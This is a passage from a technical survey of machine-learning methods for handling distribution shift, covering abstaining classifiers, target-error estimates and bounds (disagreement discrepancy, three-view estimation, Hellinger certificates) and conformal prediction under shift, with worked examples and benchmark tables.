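A symmetry argument shows that a few validators are enough. Suppose we draw K validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution over policies. On any journey, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the main policy before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). With 99 validators, it is at most 1%. A result from game theory extends this bound to every policy that fits the demonstrations, if the learner draws the validators from a suitable distribution.

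If Rejectron were applied separately at each step, the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth for deterministic policies, provided the total loss over a journey stays bounded. For journeys of 100 steps, it could therefore need about 10,000 times fewer demonstrations. For stochastic policies, the number of labelled demonstrations needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, even for a single step. Goel, Pei and Wang also give guarantees for experts outside the policy class, but these weaken as the mismatch grows.

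The guarantee covers only losses incurred before the model stops. It suits a car that can pull over safely, but stopping in the middle of a motorway or a surgical operation may itself cause an accident.

### Fit to practice

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, list three obstacles to using Rejectron directly. Rejectron handles only two classes, its training sets grow with the square of the number of source examples, and nothing controls overfitting. A neural network can fit the source examples perfectly and still disagree with another network almost anywhere else, so Rejectron might abstain on far too many inputs.

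Their own method, Detectron, also trains models to disagree, but it weights the target inputs so lightly that agreement on the source comes first, which makes the copies unnecessary. It then compares how much disagreement it can produce on the target and on new source data. On images and tables, it detected harmful shifts better than earlier methods, sometimes with only ten target inputs. But detecting a shift does not bound the target error, and an undetected shift may still be harmful.

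The theoretical guarantees also depend on conditions that are difficult to check. Most of the efficient algorithms require source inputs with a known and simple distribution, such as the normal distribution or uniform binary features. A user can test this on source data, but photographs and medical records will usually fail the test. Rejectron doesn't require this, but it needs a training method that finds the best function in the class, and for many classes no efficient method exists.

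The assumption of a shared labelling function is a more serious problem because unlabelled data cannot confirm it. If the correct labels in A changed between source and target, a learner that sees target inputs without their labels would keep answering there. Abstention protects against unfamiliar inputs, but not against familiar inputs whose labels have changed.

Refusals can also fall mainly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial gender classifiers that were highly inaccurate on photographs of people with dark skin, probably because the training data contained mostly light-skinned faces. A PQ learner might refuse to classify most of the people these systems misclassified. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data, even if that costs more, or not using machine learning at all.

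## Bounding target error before relying on the model

Someone with a trained model and no target labels has to decide whether its target error is low enough. Garg and colleagues proved that source labels and unlabelled target inputs cannot determine this for every classifier without an assumption about the shift. Of the two remaining kinds of check, one assumes something about the model's likely mistakes or the structure of the target, and gives an error figure instead of a tester's yes-or-no answer. The other gives an error figure that is valid for shifts up to a stated size.

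### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives each label a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence on target inputs. This estimate is correct if the probabilities are calibrated on the target, but a classifier calibrated on the source is seldom calibrated on a new domain.

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, needs only a count:

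1. On held-out source data, find the threshold for which the share of inputs with lower confidence equals the model's error rate.
2. Estimate target error as the share of target inputs with confidence below that threshold.

If the model gets 51 of 1,000 source inputs wrong, the confidence threshold lies just above the 51st lowest confidence. If 180 of 1,000 target inputs fall below it, the estimated error is 18%. The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as there are equally many of each.

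Whether the share of predictions below the confidence threshold still matches the error rate on the target depends on the shift. Suppose the sign of a shape measurement gives the label, and its size is uniformly distributed between 1 and 9. A colour feature, +1 or −1, matches the label for 80% of source inputs. The model adds three times the colour to the shape measurement and predicts the sign of the total, with more confidence the further the total is from zero. It errs when the colour is misleading and the size is below 3. This happens for a quarter of the inputs with misleading colours, so the source error is 5%. The matching threshold is a distance of 1 from zero, because the total is closer than that only when the colour is misleading and the size is between 2 and 4, which also happens for a quarter of the inputs with misleading colours.

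If the colour matches the label for only 10% of target inputs, the error and the estimate both rise to 22.5%. If instead the colours stay as in the source and the sizes shrink to between 1 and 3, every misleading colour causes a mistake. The error is then 20%, but only half of these inputs fall below the threshold, so the estimate is 10%. For this type of problem in general, Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate is right when only the misleading feature's reliability changes, and show that a narrower range of the true feature makes the model look too accurate.

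The next table gives average estimation errors, in percentage points, for image networks. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 merge ImageNet classes into broader ones, so the target data can contain kinds of animal or object that the training data lacked.

| Target | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 4.9 | 8.5 |
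| Living-17, familiar kinds | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar kinds | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 18.3 | 29.9 |

The direction of these errors matters more to a cautious user than their size. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested the estimates on 11 vision benchmarks with several training methods. Among models not trained to align source and target features, thresholded confidence gave an error estimate at least as high as the true error in only 30% of cases, and average confidence in only 12%. When the two methods overstated accuracy, they did so by an average of about 8 and 12 points respectively, and the gap grew as the true error rose, so the estimates are least reliable for distant targets. Even with a safety margin learned from the other datasets,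 the estimates fell somewhat short of the intended reliability on a new dataset.

### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

Rosenfeld and Garg propose a bound that errs on the side of caution. For a model h and any other classifier h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

$$\Delta(h,h')=\Pr_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)]$$

If h′ is the true labelling function y*, each disagreement is a mistake, so

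$$R_T(h)=R_S(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$$

This equation is exact, but the last term depends on target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of y*, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;\hat R_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

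where the hats mark estimates from held-out samples of n_S source examples and n_T target inputs. Suppose the source error is 5% and the critic disagrees with the model on 2% of source inputs and 22% of target inputs. With 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the bound is 5 + 20 + 3.4 = 28.4%. With only 68 target inputs, as in some of the tests, the last term alone is at least 18 points.

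The bound resembles Ben-David's, but it compares the critic with one model rather than comparing all pairs of models, and it has no λ term. If the critic in the four-cell example can be any labelling of the cells, it reverses the model's labels in B and C on the near target. The discrepancy is then 0.3 and the bound is 0.351, compared with 0.515 for Ben-David's bound and a true error of 0.113. On the far target, the critic reverses the labels in C and D, which gives a bound of 0.851.

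In practice the critic is a linear classifier that takes either the network's internal features or its class scores as input. The true labelling function need not be linear, because the bound requires only that training finds a linear critic whose discrepancy is at least as large as that function's. Rosenfeld and Garg defend this assumption by arguing that real labels are not chosen to make a particular model fail, whereas the critic is trained to choose labels that do.

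They call the bound "almost" provable because of this assumption. They point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so unlabelled data cannot confirm it. The assumption can fail badly when the features hide the shift. For example, with the earlier feature map that treats D as A, the critic has to treat the two cells alike, so the bound on the far target is 0.251 even if the true error is 0.765.

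Methods that align source and target features make this situation more likely. A critic with discrepancy Δ can tell source from target inputs with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, so training that makes the domains indistinguishable also keeps the discrepancy small, whatever the true error. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that their bound would be less reliable for such models, and the results match this prediction. In the next table, "held" is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the method's figure, and "distance" is the average difference between the two in percentage points.

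| Method | Held, ordinary features | Distance | Held, aligned features | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 | 2% | 10.8 |
| Thresholded confidence | 30% | 6.7 | 18% | 8.4 |
| Critic on all features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on class scores | 99% | 15.0 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling term | 76% | 8.3 | 42% | 6.4 |

A user who wants a bound that nearly always holds has to accept one that is typically 15 to 28 points too high. Such a bound may still be informative, since it stayed below 100% even for models whose accuracy had dropped by as much as 70%.

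### Tighter bounds and better critics

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) aims to make the bound less pessimistic. Where source and target overlap, training pulls the critic towards both agreement and disagreement. The overlap-aware version weights the disagreement loss on each target input by a domain classifier's probability that the input came from the target. On the near target, a perfect domain classifier would give weights of 0.33 in A, 0.57 in B and 0.75 in C. Disagreement in B then counts 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.23 in the critic's favour on the target but 0.3 against it on the source, so the best critic reverses only C and the bound falls from 0.351 to 0.251.

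The theorem behind this version also assumes that, within the region of overlap, the model's mistakes make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. The near target violates this assumption, since all three cells lie in the overlap and mistakes make up 0.113 of the target but 0.051 of the source. The bound of 0.251 still holds here, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

On the benchmarks, the overlap-aware bound with class scores and ordinary features was 11.9 points from the true error on average, compared with 15.3 for the original in the same tests. Both bounds were set to hold with 99% probability, but the overlap-aware bound held in only 93.4% of cases, compared with 98.9% for the original. Mishra and Liu suspect that the overlap-aware bound sometimes overestimates the overlap. Aligned features make this more likely, because they make the domains look alike even when the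 model has lost information it needs on the target.

A separate problem affects the training of the critic. Counting disagreements gives no gradient, so training has to use a smooth substitute, and Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved in December 2025 that the existing substitutes can fail with more than two classes. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's score for the model's label with the average score of the other labels. With K classes, the best critic under this loss agrees with the model wherever

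$$\frac{K}{2K-2}\;<\;\frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)}\;<\;1$$

even though disagreement there would increase the discrepancy. With ten classes, the lower limit is 0.56. If the four-cell problem had ten classes, cell B, with a ratio of 0.75, would fall in this range on the near target. The critic would agree with the model there, and its discrepancy would be 0.2 instead of 0.3. More data or a larger critic would not correct this, and a discrepancy that is too small can make the bound invalid.

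Marchant and colleagues propose a loss of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives to the model's label. They state that minimising this loss always leads to the largest discrepancy, given unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. That seems to require a further condition on how the critic divides the remaining probability. In cell B the loss is lowest at p = 0.43, and if the other nine labels share the rest equally, the model's label is still the most probable, so the critic still agrees with the model.

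The new loss works better in experiments, finding the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. When Marchant and colleagues altered half the target images to make the bound fail, the new loss found a larger discrepancy than both older losses every time. With ten target inputs from a heart-disease dataset, it improved Detectron's detection score from 0.82 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, better training of the critic does not remove the assumption about y*, and on the benchmarks the error bounds from both the old loss and the new one failed more often than they should at small values of δ, which a cautious user would choose.

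### Error estimates from three independent views

All these methods start from the source. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) instead estimates the error from unlabelled target inputs alone, so the target can be arbitrarily far from the source. It assumes that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the label. For a medical diagnosis, the views might be a scan, a blood test and a questionnaire, if the disease is the only thing that links them.

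Three simple classifiers show why this is enough. Each sees one view, and each has the same accuracy on both of two classes. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the accuracies and c = 2a − 1 for each classifier's advantage over guessing. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so independence gives

$$2\Pr[\text{1 and 2 agree}]-1=c_1c_2$$

Suppose that, on the target, classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8 and the first classifier is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives accuracies of 80% and 70% for the second and third classifiers.

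The general method allows many classes and different error rates for each. It applies to losses that split into a known part and one term per view, as when three networks add up their scores before turning them into probabilities. Let h_v be the list of scores that view v gives the k classes, M_v the matrix of average scores for each true class, and π the class shares. Independence gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h_v]=M_v\pi,\qquad \mathbb{E}[h_vh_u^{\top}]=M_v\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,M_u^{\top}\quad(u\ne v)$$

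$$\mathbb{E}[h_1\otimes h_2\otimes h_3]_{abc}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\,(M_1)_{aj}(M_2)_{bj}(M_3)_{cj}$$

The left sides of the equations are averages over unlabelled inputs. Tensor decomposition, a standard technique, solves the equations for M_v and π, which determine the risk. With only two views, the solution is not unique.

Even with three, the equations do not determine which class is which. In the small example, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. Steinhardt and Liang choose the assignment of labels that gives the lowest risk, so their estimate is right only if the model's predictions still match the correct labels on average. If the meanings of 0 and 1 were reversed in the target, the estimated error would be close to zero for a model that was nearly always wrong.

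In practice, the number of inputs required grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes. It does not depend on the number of features. Halving the estimate's error takes four times as many inputs. The estimate also needs more data when a class is rare or the scores barely distinguish two classes.

If the views are dependent, the calculation treats shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Suppose blurred scanner images and mislabelled blood samples tend to occur in the same busy clinics, and this raises the agreement between classifiers 1 and 2 from 74% to 85% without changing their accuracies. The first classifier's estimated error is then 2% instead of 10%. If all three classifiers always make the same mistakes, the estimated error is zero.

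Steinhardt and Liang partly address dependence between views that comes from subtypes of a class. For example, people write the digit 4 in several ways, and the style affects every part of the image. The method still works if the views are independent given the subtype and the scores distinguish the subtypes. They leave other kinds of dependence as an open question.

Their experiment guaranteed independence by building each test image from three random MNIST images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They then distorted the images by changing each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the centre. The estimate followed the model's true risk accurately from no distortion to severe distortion. This confirms the mathematics, but it is little evidence of how often the assumption holds, because neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs are far from independent.

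### Certificates for a stated amount of shift

A user may prefer a statement such as "the error is at most 30% for any target within this distance". Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, provide one that treats the model as a black box. It uses the Hellinger distance H, which for discrete distributions satisfies

$$H^2(S,T)=1-\sum_z\sqrt{S(z)\,T(z)}$$

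where z is an input with its label. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when part of the target lies outside the source support.

For error rates there is a short derivation. Sort all examples into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Merging examples into groups cannot increase the Hellinger distance, so

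$$\sqrt{R_SR_T}+\sqrt{(1-R_S)(1-R_T)}\;\ge\;1-H^2$$

Solving for the largest possible R_T gives Weber and colleagues' bound, which takes a compact form with angles:

$$R_T\;\le\;\sin^2(\varphi+\theta),\qquad \sin\varphi=\sqrt{R_S},\quad \cos\theta=1-H^2$$

The bound reaches 1 when the angles add up to 90 degrees. For the four-cell model, φ is 13 degrees. The near target is at a Hellinger distance of 0.24, so θ is 19 degrees and the bound is 0.286. The far target is at 0.83, so θ is 72 degrees and the bound is 0.99, which is practically vacuous.

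For other bounded losses, the Hellinger certificate needs only the mean and variance of the loss on source data, so it scales to large networks. Weber and colleagues computed what they describe as the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind for ImageNet. In a comparison on simulated data, the Hellinger certificate hardly depended on network size, while two certificates based on the Wasserstein distance became looser as the networks grew because they depend on how sharply the network's output can change.

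Another test of the bound used digits whose colour predicts the label in the training data. The target data contained a growing share of digits with the colours reversed, and the bound stayed quite close to the true error. This shift is nearly the worst case the bound allows for, since it adds exactly the examples that the model gets wrong. On each of two other datasets, the true errors under 100,000 random changes in class proportions were well below the bound, which has to cover every shift of the same size.

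The distance is hard to estimate. Weber and colleagues call this largely an open problem for Hellinger distance on realistic data. Comparing a few features does not help, because it can miss part of the shift and so gives only a lower limit on the distance. Without other knowledge of the target, a user can state how much shift the model can tolerate but not whether the target is within that range.

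### Conformal prediction under bounded shift

Conformal prediction is the general method behind the earlier prediction sets for label shift, which contain the true label at a chosen rate. It scores each possible label by how poorly it fits the input. Without shift, a set with 90% coverage includes every label that scores below roughly the 90th percentile of the true labels' scores on a held-out calibration sample. This coverage holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets.

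That percentile gives 90% coverage on average over calibration samples, but an unlucky sample can give less. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, an August 2026 paper, therefore study thresholds that give the stated coverage for all but a small share β of calibration samples. One way is to raise the percentile by

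$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2K}}$$

where K is the number of calibration examples. With β = 0.05 and K = 1,000, the threshold moves from the 90th percentile to about the 94th. With fewer than 170 examples, this version has to include every label, although a sharper calculation works from 29 examples.

Under a shift, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between source and target, because that distance limits the change in the probability of any event. Sets with 90% source coverage have the following guarantees:

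| Total variation distance | Guaranteed target coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.3 (near target) | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.8 (far target) | 10% |
| 0.9 or more | none |

Raising the threshold in advance helps only with small shifts. To keep 90% coverage at a distance of 0.05, one can aim for 95% on the source. At a distance of 0.1, the source coverage would have to be 100%, and beyond that only a prediction set containing every label guarantees 90% coverage.

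Long and colleagues also consider a shift that moves every true label's score by at most η. Adding η to the threshold restores the guarantee. If a source score was below the old threshold, the matching target score is below the new one, so coverage cannot fall. This works even if source and target share no inputs, as long as matching scores stay within η of each other.

Increasing η makes the sets larger. Suppose a label's score is 1 minus its probability, and the source threshold is 0.7, so that the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. With η = 0.1 it contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2, and with η = 0.3 it contains all labels. The user can measure set size on unlabelled target inputs, but η concerns the scores of true labels, which remain unknown. Long and colleagues suggest setting η from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or varying it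 to see how the sets grow.

DRO leads to a similar correction. Over a Wasserstein ball of this type, the worst-case threshold is the sample percentile plus the radius. Even without shift, certifying a radius requires a limit on how thinly the scores are spread, which the conformal correction doesn't need. This limit is usually unknown. In simulations with 1,000 examples, DRO with tuned radii gave thresholds 3 to 10% too high, compared with 4 to 22% for the conformal version above, but tuning the radius loses the guarantee.

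A more flexible model, based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, allows most scores to move by at most η and a share τ to move by any amount. The threshold again rises by η, and guaranteed coverage falls by τ. Suppose that on the far target the scores in A, B and C all lie within η of one another, while the scores in D could be anything. Then τ is 0.7, and sets with 90% source coverage are guaranteed 20% coverage on the target.
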